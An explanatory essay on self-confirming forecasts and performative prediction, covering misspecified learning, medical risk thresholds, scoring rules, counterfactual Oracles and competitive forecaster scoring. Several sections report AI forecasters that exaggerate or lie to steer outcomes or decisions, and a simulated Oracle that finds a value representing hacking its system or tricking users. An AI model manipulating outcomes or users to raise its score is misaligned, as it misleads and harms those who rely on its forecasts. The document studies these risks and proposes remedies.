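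The game has to stay fixed while the error shrinks. If the game gains players, rounds or actions, the margin m may shrink too, and the error may be larger than m/2 at every stage. High stakes also make small errors in probabilities matter more. If a gamble pays 1,000 with probability p, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in p changes its expected value by 1, enough to cancel a margin of 1.

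A similar result holds for learning, with a margin of fit instead of payoff. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses and, at some equilibrium, the one the learner believes fits strictly better than every other. Frick and colleagues (2021) prove that beliefs converge to this equilibrium belief with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided they start close enough to it. They note that this can fail with infinitely many hypotheses.

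### Ties between hypotheses

Without identification there may be no margin of fit. Suppose the farmer has two theories, one in which the untried crop succeeds 20% of the time and one in which it succeeds 50% of the time. She never plants it, but every year she sees whether there is a frost. If both theories give frost its true probability of 50%, she learns nothing about the crop from the frosts, and her odds between the theories never change.

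Now suppose the 20% theory puts the probability of frost at 49% and the 50% theory puts it at 48%. Both are nearly right about frost, but 49% fits better, so she ends up certain that the untried crop succeeds only 20% of the time. If the frost figures were swapped, she would become certain of 50%, although in both cases her data contain no information about the crop.

Making the errors smaller doesn't help in the long run. If the theories' frost probabilities are 49.9% and 49.8%, her belief still has the same limit, but the odds between the theories take about 380,000 years to shift by a factor of ten, compared with about 3,800 years for the larger errors.

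A tie can also be harmless. If the team's output depends only on his effort and the combined ability of its members, the overconfident man cannot tell his own ability from his teammate's. Heidhues and colleagues show that he then underrates the teammate by just enough to get their combined ability right, so he chooses the right effort.

Ties are more dangerous when learning creates them. Frick and colleagues (2020) consider someone who, once certain of any state, chooses an action whose results don't depend on the state. The equilibrium condition then doesn't depend on the true state, and every state satisfies it. This is natural when getting information takes money or effort, since a person who feels certain has no reason to get more. Something similar can happen when people learn from one another's choices.

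Their 2021 paper works out an example. A woman wants to know her own ability ω, which has finitely many possible levels. In each period she chooses how much feedback to seek, γ, and gets good news with probability

γω + β,

where β is the base rate of good news, which has nothing to do with her. She thinks the base rate is β̂. If feedback is free, she always seeks as much as possible, and as long as β̂ is close enough to β she learns her ability exactly.

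If more feedback costs more, she seeks less of it as she grows confident, and γ approaches zero. With some cost functions, such as γ³, she would still learn the truth if she had the right base rate. But with those costs, any error in the base rate, however small, makes her certain that she has the highest possible ability if β̂ is below β, or the lowest if β̂ is above β, whatever her true ability is.

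Suppose her ability could be 0.2 or 0.6 and is really 0.2. The base rate is 30%, but she thinks it is 29%.

| Feedback sought, γ | True share of good news | Share she expects if ability is 0.2 | Share she expects if ability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36% | 35% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

The truth fits better when she seeks a lot of feedback. When she seeks little, she gets slightly more good news than she can explain, and high ability fits better because it accounts for more of that news. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.05. If the error in the base rate were 0.01 of a percentage point instead of 1 point, the threshold would be about 0.0005, but γ would still drop below it, because γ falls towards zero as she becomes sure of her ability. She can therefore keep believing that her ability is 0.6, but not that it is 0.2.

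With γ held at 0.01, the odds in favour of high ability rise tenfold about every 15,000 observations, so a person with a few hundred pieces of feedback would hardly notice the change.

The closed-graph property holds in this example, but it doesn't prevent a small error in the base rate from causing a large error in a woman's belief about her ability. Even with the correct base rate, certainty about any ability level is an equilibrium, since someone who is certain seeks no feedback and sees nothing to contradict her. Her false belief is therefore already in E(0). With the correct base rate, she would never have reached that belief, because her observations on the way would have led her to the truth. If she had to seek a minimum amount of feedback, keeping γ at 0.06 or more, an error of one percentage point in the base rate would no longer stop her from learning her true ability.

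## How can a one-pound push carry a self-confirming prediction to an extreme?

When people act on a forecast, an error of one pound can move the accurate forecast by a million. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give. He then tears up the cheque and writes another for £1 less than whatever figure the charity names.

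If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999, and if it predicts £999,999, it gets £999,998. Only a prediction of £0 comes true, because the donor can't give less than nothing, so a charity that insists on being accurate gets no money.

If the donor adds £1 instead of subtracting it, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000, the most he can give. A penny would have the same effect as a pound. The size of the original cheque makes no difference either. If it had been for £50,000, the accurate predictions would still be £0 for the donor who subtracts and £2,000,000 for the donor who adds.

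If a donor gave exactly what the charity predicted, every figure from £0 to £2,000,000 would be self-confirming. Subtracting a pound eliminates all of them except the bad outcome, £0, which was already possible. The farmer's frost figures similarly broke the tie between her two theories.

### The slope of the response

A less perverse donor would give some weight to his original plan. Suppose he puts weight b on the prediction P and 1 − b on the original £1,000,000, then subtracts £1. His response map, within the limits of £0 and £2,000,000, is

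f(P) = (1 − b)·1,000,000 + b·P − 1.

Without the final −1, the self-confirming prediction would be £1,000,000 for any b below 1. With it, solving f(P) = P gives

P* = 1,000,000 − 1/(1 − b).

| Weight on the prediction, b | Self-confirming prediction | Shift caused by the £1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £999,999 | £1 |
| 0.5 | £999,998 | £2 |
| 0.999 | £999,000 | £1,000 |
| 0.999999 | £0 | £1,000,000 |

The £1 push has a larger effect when b is close to 1 because it feeds back through the prediction. If the gift falls by £1, the charity must predict £1 less, which lowers the gift by a further b pounds, and so on. The gift falls by a total of 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) pounds.

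A similar limit applies to any response map f whose slope never exceeds some b < 1 in absolute value. Suppose a forecaster uses a slightly wrong map g, which differs from f by at most ε at every announcement. If x* is the fixed point of f and y* is a fixed point of g, then

|y* − x*| = |g(y*) − f(x*)| ≤ |g(y*) − f(y*)| + |f(y*) − f(x*)| ≤ ε + b|y* − x*|,

and therefore

|y* − x*| ≤ ε / (1 − b).

The same factor limited the overconfident man's error about his teammate. The donor's pound moves the prediction by exactly as much as the bound allows, so the bound can't be tightened without a further assumption.

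One such assumption is that a higher forecast never raises the outcome. The fixed point then moves by at most ε, however steep the map is. If y* is above x*, then f(y*) ≤ f(x*) = x*, so y* = g(y*) ≤ f(y*) + ε ≤ x* + ε. The same argument works if y* is below x*. For example, if a donor gives £2,000,000 minus whatever the charity predicts, the self-confirming prediction is £1,000,000. If he gives a pound less than this rule specifies, the self-confirming prediction falls by only 50p. The fixed point is most sensitive when the map's slope is close to +1.

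### Learning by repeated correction

A forecaster who doesn't know the response map might announce whatever happened last time. With the original donor, for whom b = 1, a charity that does this and first predicts £1,000,000 lowers its prediction by £1 each round. It takes a million rounds to reach zero, or more than 2,700 years at one round a day. Its forecasts would look very accurate throughout, because each would be wrong by only £1.

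With b = 0.999999, the charity would move even more slowly, covering only 63% of the distance to the self-confirming prediction in a million rounds. With b = 0.5, it would be within a penny of that prediction after ten rounds. The extreme is therefore a practical concern mainly when the forecaster can work out the fixed point directly or the push is much larger than a pound. For example, if the donor subtracted £1,000 each time, the charity would reach zero in a thousand rounds.

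Laboratory markets show how much the sign of the slope matters to real people. In an experiment described by Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, six people repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their average forecast, without knowing the formula. The formula was

price = 60 + s·(average forecast − 60) + a small random shock,

where s was 20/21 in some markets and −20/21 in others. In both, 60 was the only self-confirming price. But if everyone forecast 80, the price would be about 79 in the first kind of market and 41 in the second, so people had far more reason to change their forecasts in the second.

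In the markets with a negative slope, the price reached 60 within five or six periods. In those with a positive slope, the forecasters agreed after two or three periods, but on the wrong price, and the price kept swinging around 60. Hommes calls such situations almost self-fulfilling equilibria.

Part of the difference can be calculated from one forecasting rule that Hommes considers, which puts 65% weight on the last price and 35% on the last forecast. If everyone used it, each period would close about 73% of the remaining gap in the negative markets and only 3% in the positive ones. Hommes attributes the swings to people extrapolating recent price trends, a strategy that did well in the positive markets and so attracted more followers. The bound on the fixed point doesn't rule out these swings, because it limits where the accurate forecast lies and not how people look for it.

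### When an accurate forecast exists

Social scientists once worried that accurate public forecasts might be impossible because people would always react to them. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome has finite lower and upper limits and the response map, which gives the outcome for each forecast, is continuous. When the forecast is at the lower limit, the outcome can't be below it, and when the forecast is at the upper limit, the outcome can't be above it. By continuity, the forecast and outcome must then be equal somewhere at or between the limits. On a graph, the response map has to cross or touch the 45° line, where outcome equals forecast.

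The theorem doesn't help anyone find the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would need to know the whole response map, including how far people will believe the announcement. Critics have also attacked the assumptions. Harel (2026) reports in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* that one critic suggested the theorem might be logically sound but apply to nothing.

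Continuity is the weaker of the two assumptions. Armstrong's generous donor could give £1 more than any prediction up to £1,999,999, but nothing if the prediction is higher. No prediction would then be accurate, although nearly all would be off by only £1.

Harel discusses a more realistic case, in which an economist forecasts a low price for wheat, growers switch to other crops, and the resulting shortage pushes the price up. Suppose all the growers switch if the forecast is below £100 a tonne, which makes the price £120. Otherwise they all plant wheat, which makes the price £80. Every forecast is then wrong. If the growers had many different thresholds, supply would change more gradually, and some forecast between £80 and £120 would be approximately right.

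Even without an obvious jump in behaviour, a forecast that gets the probabilities right may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied forecasts in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that such a forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

An upward jump is less of an obstacle, because if the outcome never falls as the forecast rises, at least one forecast is always accurate. There may be several, as there were for the farm adviser. Bank runs are similar. Depositors all rush to withdraw their money if they believe an announcement that everyone will, and leave it in the bank if they believe an announcement that nobody will.

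Palacio-Vera distinguishes between people who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In his model, when everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible. The forecaster's main problem is then credibility. When enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it.

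The slope condition rules out multiple fixed points, because the average slope between any two of them is exactly 1. Without the condition, a small error can also make a fixed point disappear. Suppose a donor gives what the charity predicts if it predicts £0 or £1,000,000, and slightly less than it predicts otherwise. If he then takes another pound off every gift, £0 is the only accurate prediction left. This can happen even if his response map is continuous, because the map can touch the 45° line at £1,000,000 without crossing it.

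### How strongly do real outcomes respond to forecasts?

Armstrong concedes that his donor is implausible. Large donations usually result from a long process involving several people with particular aims, and a prediction is unlikely to change them much. He thinks that where predictions do fulfil themselves, notably in politics, the outcome could often have gone either way without them. In most cases, he expects the outcome with a prediction to be fairly close to the outcome without one, which would mean that the slope of the response map is usually small.

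He mainly worries about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. He imagines the owner of a company worth a million dollars, with yearly profits of $100,000, who asks a clever AI to forecast next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes the AI has foreseen some disaster, closes the company and makes no profit. If the answer is ten million, the owner searches the company's projects for one that could earn that much. He finds a single, very risky venture and cancels everything else to pay for it, and the venture succeeds.

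A forecast of $10 million is harder to make true than a forecast of zero, because the owner can always close the company but can earn $10 million only by picking a project capable of it. Armstrong's example also doesn't depend on a small error. The response map could be almost flat around $100,000, so a forecaster that started there and corrected gradually would stay nearby. The danger comes from a forecaster that considers very different figures, and whether it would announce one depends on how it is rewarded.

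### Medical risk models

Hospital procedures often respond abruptly to forecasts. A statistical model estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, and doctors give a treatment only if the estimate is above a threshold. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a rule can harm patients while the model appears to work well.

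Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model trained on its records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

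Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and radiotherapy has no effect on the slow-growing kind. The table uses the *AUC*, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival with a slow-growing tumour | Survival with a fast-growing tumour | AUC |
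|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The new rule halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. It also makes the two groups easier to tell apart, so the AUC rises. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after doctors start using it as before. This is a weaker condition than self-confirmation, which requires the forecast itself to come true. Their proof assumes two groups of patients and a treatment that doctors either give or withhold. Before using the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, and the mix of patients stays the same.

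Under these conditions, the AUC can't fall if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group. If that outcome is survival and everyone used to get the treatment, withdrawing it from a group it was helping harms that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated cases in which treatment helped one group and harmed the other. Some harmful models still had a higher AUC after deployment, and across the simulations the increase could exceed 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The paper used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

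A model's AUC can fall because patients are getting better treatment. If doctors start giving an effective heart drug to high-risk patients who previously got nothing, those patients' risk becomes more like everyone else's. The model then separates the groups less well, and a hospital might abandon it for that reason.

Comparing predicted with actual survival would expose the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities are correct both before and after deployment, then deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes don't depend on it. However, if the hospital then refits the model to its new records, the model will predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. These patients will still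 go untreated and 20% will survive, so the new forecast is self-confirming.

The hospital's mistake in the example is to assume that patients with a poor chance of survival have little to gain from treatment. The model's predictions are exactly right for the old treatment policy, but a less accurate model that ranked the groups in the same way would do the same harm.

However, a threshold can turn a small error into a large one when a group is close to it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Under this rule, doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. These patients might include people who have had a stem-cell transplant.

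Suppose 10.5% of these transplant patients would survive with ECMO and 3% without it. Forecasts of 10.5% and 3% are then both self-confirming. If the model initially predicts 9.5%, one percentage point too low, the patients don't get ECMO, only 3% survive, and a model refitted to the new records predicts 3%. Better machines might later raise survival with ECMO to 20%, but the hospital's records would not show it, because no one in this group would be getting ECMO.

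## Does rewarding accuracy lead a forecaster to a self-confirming prediction?

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster according to the probability they announced and what then happened. The quadratic rule, for example, imposes a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the announced probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

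q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

When the forecaster can't affect q, the best report is p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.22 for reporting 80%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A rule is *strictly proper* if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

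The last term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event. It is highest when q is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A forecaster who can change q can therefore reduce the penalty by making the event more predictable, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate.

Suppose a critic publishes the probability that a new play will sell out, and people are more likely to book if they expect a full house. The true probability is f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p, so each extra point in the forecast raises it by a quarter of a point. The only self-confirming forecast is 70%, with an expected penalty of 0.210. If the critic announces 80% instead, the true probability is 72.5%. His error adds 0.006 to the penalty, but the uncertainty term falls from 0.210 to 0.199, so the total falls to 0.205.

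In general, the expected penalty is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best report, unless it is 0 or 1, satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The error is the slope of the response map times the distance between the report and 50%. The table applies this formula to straight-line response maps for which 70% is the only accurate forecast.

| Slope of the response map | Report with the best expected score | True probability after that report | Error in percentage points |
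|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% | 6 |

The error is smaller in the last row than in the one above because the outcome follows the forecast more closely, but the outcome is further from 70%.

### How inaccurate is the best report?

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are response maps with a slope below 1, and so a single fixed point, where some other report scores better than the fixed point. These maps are not rare. Under the quadratic rule, a best report between 0 and 1 is accurate only if it is exactly one half or the response map is exactly flat there. For a smooth response map chosen at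 random, the probability that either condition holds is zero.

The error is small if the forecaster has little influence. If the slope never exceeds L in absolute value, the best report under the quadratic rule is within L/2 of the true probability, because no report is more than ½ from even odds. If L is below 1, the report is also within

L / (2(1 − L))

of the self-confirming forecast. With a slope of 0.25, these limits are 12.5 and 16.7 percentage points. For slopes up to one half, some response maps reach both limits, so neither can be tightened.

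Other rules have different limits. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, and let g be the slope of G. Then g measures how much the forecaster gains if the event becomes more likely, and its own slope g′ measures how severely the rule punishes inaccuracy. The formula for the error becomes

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p) / g′(p).

Under the logarithmic rule, the ratio g/g′ is at most about 0.22 in absolute value, so the largest possible error is less than half as big as under the quadratic rule. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and a large enough K makes the error as small as desired.

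Such a rule is hard to use. K has to be 25 to keep the error below one percentage point when the slope may be as high as 0.25. A given misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 270,000 times as much when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule guaranteeing very accurate reports has very uneven stakes. They warn that an AI trained on such a rule may forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

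With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. When the slope limit L is small, every rule allows an error at least proportional to L.

The same researchers ran simulations with five possible outcomes, the quadratic rule and 1,000 random linear response maps. In the 948 cases that finished within the time limit, the best report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-confirming forecast. Half of the reports were off by more than 0.076 and a quarter by more than 0.138. Errors above 5–10% were therefore common, but the random maps gave the forecaster a lot of influence, with slopes mostly between about 0.3 and 0.8. If Armstrong is right that real outcomes usually respond only weakly to forecasts, typical errors would be much smaller.

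People could use a powerful forecaster safely by consulting it only when there is a single accurate forecast and that forecast is harmless, if the forecaster reports fixed points. But a forecaster that maximises its score generally doesn't report them. In the table, 70% is the only accurate forecast in every row, yet someone who had checked that a 70% chance was acceptable could end up with a 94% chance.

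With several fixed points, the forecaster may also favour a bad one. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. Under the quadratic rule, the AI minimises its expected penalty by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6%. That expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10%. The exponential rule would keep the AI close to a fixed point, but the AI would favour the one at 90%. Under a mirror-image rule it would favour the one at 10%, so the designer would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

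### Refitting to the latest data

A forecaster can also pursue accuracy without exploiting his influence. Suppose the critic starts at 50% and then forecasts, each season, the frequency observed the season before. His next forecasts are 65%, 68.75% and 69.7%, and they approach 70%. Each one is the forecast that would have scored best against last season's results, treating those results as fixed.

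Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this procedure for prediction models in general. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if

θ = θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] when z is drawn from D(θ_S).

A stable model stays the same when it is refitted to the data it generates. A *performatively optimal* model θ_O minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ), so changing θ also changes the data. When the model is just a forecast and the scoring rule is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-confirming ones. For the critic, a forecast of 70% is stable, while 80% is performatively optimal.

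In a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast that differs from one half by θ makes the true probability differ from one half by μ + εθ. The stable value of θ is then μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). In the critic's case, μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25, so the stable value is 0.2 and the optimal value is 0.3.

They proved that refitting converges under three conditions:

- A change of size d in the parameters shifts the data by at most εd. They measure the shift by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
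- The loss is *strongly convex* in θ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ > 0.
- The slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β per unit change in either the parameters or the data.

One round of refitting then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated refitting converges to a single stable model. For the quadratic rule, β and γ are equal, so εβ/γ equals ε, the slope of the response map.

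Without the second condition, even the slightest influence can prevent convergence. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is εθ. The only stable value is 0. But if θ starts at 0.001, y is slightly positive, so the best fit to the data is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the best fit becomes θ = 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens for any ε above zero, although the losses are never larger than ε.

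Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that a forecaster who refits to a mixture of current and earlier datasets reaches a stable model in a wider range of cases than one who refits only to current data.

Even when refitting converges, it reaches the stable model only in the limit. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), people in practice stop once the updates are small enough. They may stop far too early if the slope is close to 1, as it was for the charity that corrected its forecast by only £1 a round.

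A stable model is close to an optimal one if influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. With stronger influence, refitting can converge to a stable model with the highest possible loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which this happens, and the gap between the highest and lowest loss can be as large as desired.

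The critic can face the same problem. If 50% is the only accurate forecast and the slope is 0.75, announcing 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25, more than any other report, while announcing 100% would halve the penalty. Announcing the accurate forecast therefore hurts the critic's score, but it doesn't necessarily hurt anyone else, because a play isn't worse for being hard to predict. But if the loss measures something people care about, such as a bank's losses on loans, stability is a poor goal.

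How developers train an AI forecaster affects whether it exploits its influence on outcomes. Standard gradient-based training takes the observed outcome as given and adjusts the model so that it would have predicted that outcome better. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that, if this training converges, it leads to self-confirming forecasts. Trying out many forecasts and reinforcing the ones that score best leads to optimal forecasts instead, as does choosing between learning algorithms by their total score. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that a model trained only on historical data might start to exploit its influence once it can affect outcomes.

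### Using the wrong response map

To find the optimal report, a forecaster needs to know the response map, but usually has only an estimate of it. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) divides the resulting extra loss into a part due to limited data, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a part due to misspecification, which doesn't.

A small misspecification causes only a small extra loss. If the estimated expected loss is within δ of the true one for every possible report, the report with the lowest estimated loss has a true expected loss at most 2δ above the minimum. This is because the estimate may be up to δ too low for the chosen report and up to δ too high for the best one.

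A small error in the critic's map can still greatly change his report and the outcome. Suppose the slope is exactly one half and the only self-confirming forecast is 49.9%. The critic's best report is then 0%, which gives the play about a 25% chance of selling out. If he mistakenly thinks the self-confirming forecast is 50.1%, he announces 100%, and the chance is about 75%. His map is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point at every announcement, and his expected penalty rises by only 0.001, but the play's chance of selling out rises by 50 percentage points.

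This can happen because the expected penalty is a nearly flat straight line, so reports at opposite extremes score almost the same. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) rules it out by assuming that the expected loss is strongly convex once the forecaster's influence is taken into account. The chosen model then approaches the optimal one as the misspecification shrinks to zero. The critic's penalty is strongly convex when the data are held fixed, so that weaker condition is not enough.

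*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a learner who knows only an interval for each parameter of the response. This adds error proportional to the width of the intervals, and no amount of data from before deployment can remove it. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) avoids estimating a response map. The method is to deploy slightly different models and measure how the results change, which requires being free to experiment on the people affected.

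### Taking influence out of the score

If the uncertainty term tempts a forecaster to exaggerate, one remedy is to leave it out of the score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring forecasters on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. For a forecast probability p and a true probability q, a single result can't provide an unbiased estimate of (p − q)², but two independent results y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast can, because the average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is exactly (p − q)². This would suit a play with many performances better than a single election. All self-confirming forecasts would then score equally well, which would remove the forecaster's reason to prefer extreme ones without adding a reason to prefer harmless ones.

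Armstrong's *counterfactual Oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, is scored only in rounds where a device erases its forecast before anyone reads it. These might be a random tenth of all rounds. The forecast can't influence the outcome in those rounds, so the usual guarantee of honesty applies again.

Armstrong compared several designs in a simulation where the forecast was a number between −5 and 5 and affected the outcome. An Oracle that announced the average of all past outcomes settled on a self-confirming forecast of 4 in 69% of runs, although outcomes at 4 varied so much that its forecasts were very inaccurate. In the other runs it got stuck at −5. Another Oracle tried 101 forecasts and kept the one with the lowest loss. It found a value that Armstrong had included to represent hacking the system or tricking its users. The counterfactual Oracle averaged only the outcomes of erased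 rounds and soon converged to 1, the correct average for those rounds.

The main limitation is that the Oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the play has a 60% chance of selling out without a forecast. A counterfactual Oracle would announce 60%, and if people read that, the chance would rise to 67.5%. The forecast would be off by 7.5 points, as much as the exaggerating critic's. Users also get no forecast in the rounds used to score the Oracle. And the Oracle must optimize only its score in the current round, or it could use the forecasts people do read to make later rounds easier to predict.

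The protection weakens if several groups run Oracles of this kind and erase forecasts independently. When one Oracle's forecast is erased, people can usually still read another's, so each learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. Suppose two Oracles forecast the play's chances, each with a one-in-ten chance of erasure, and the critic's response map applies when people read just one forecast. If both Oracles announce a, the frequency that each sees in its own erased rounds is

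0.9 × (0.525 + 0.25a) + 0.1 × 0.6.

The two forecasters settle where this equals a, at about 68.7%, much closer to the self-confirming 70% than to the 60% they are supposed to predict. Neither gains by trying to shift the outcome with its own forecast. But if there were several self-confirming forecasts, the pair could settle near a harmful one. The groups could prevent this by erasing all their forecasts in the same rounds, if they knew about one another and agreed to cooperate.

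### Making forecasters compete

Many forecasts influence events only through somebody's decision. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that introduces social distancing if a forecaster predicts many Covid-19 cases. If distancing always prevents a surge, and a surge always happens without it, no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can instead make one forecast for each policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both are correct whatever the government does. In general, this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

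Even when a correct forecast is possible, a false one can earn a higher score, because the forecaster can influence which option the decision-maker chooses. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work, in which one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecaster has an expected score of −0.69, because the decision-maker takes the better action, whose result is as unpredictable as possible. If the forecaster claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the other one, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody takes the better action, so the lie goes undetected. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

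Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each of them their own score minus the average score of the others. For two forecasters, with s the ordinary score for the action taken,

payment to 1 = s(forecast of 1) − s(forecast of 2).

Making the outcome more predictable raises both scores equally if both forecasts are accurate, so neither forecaster gains.

In Hudson's example, some patients in a hospital's intensive care unit have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single forecaster scores best by claiming that extra care would make death even more likely, because the hospital then withholds it and death is easy to predict. Now suppose two forecasters both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, and the hospital goes by the most favourable forecast for each option. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides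 the care. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecaster gains (0.95 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.56 on average and the other loses the same amount, so the shared lie can't be an equilibrium.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasters don't gain by lying about the other actions, but they don't necessarily lose either. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve the result, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

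Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks to predict the results of eight possible actions and letting them learn from their influence on the choice of action. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but average accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also corrected networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. It did so faster and more fully than removing their influence during training, as long as the two competing forecasts differed slightly. When a network competed against an exact copy of its own forecast, this worked about as well as removing its influence.

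The decision-maker has to stick to the rule for choosing actions even when that means ignoring the less favourable forecasts. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what they order.

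The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. A forecaster that knows more than the others about an action can expect to outscore them if the decision-maker takes it, so it has a reason to promote that action. Hudson's networks gave honest predictions despite small disagreements. But those disagreements came from randomly switching off parts of the same network, which is a much milder test than competition between forecasters with different private information.

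## How can a two-penny incentive ruin a million-pound outcome?

Even without a forecaster, two people can follow the same downward path as Armstrong's donor if each profits by naming slightly less than the other. Armstrong illustrates this with a game he calls Almost Free Lunches. Two players each privately name an amount from £0 to £1,000,000, in whole pence. Each receives the lower amount, and the player who named the higher amount pays the other £0.02. If they name the same amount, neither pays.

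A player who names a when the other names b therefore gets

- a + 0.02 if a < b,
- a if a = b,
- b − 0.02 if a > b.

If both named the maximum, each would get £1,000,000. But in the only Nash equilibrium both name £0 and get nothing.

### Why only zero survives

Suppose first that each player picks a single amount. The proof then has three steps and follows Osborne and Rubinstein's (2023) proof for a similar game in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*.

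1. Two different amounts are never an equilibrium. The higher bidder gets b − 0.02 and would get b by matching the lower bid.
2. Two equal amounts above zero are never an equilibrium. If both name x, each gets x. A player who switches to x − 0.01 gets x − 0.01 + 0.02 = x + 0.01, a penny more.
3. Two bids of zero are an equilibrium, because a player who names anything higher receives nothing and pays 2p.

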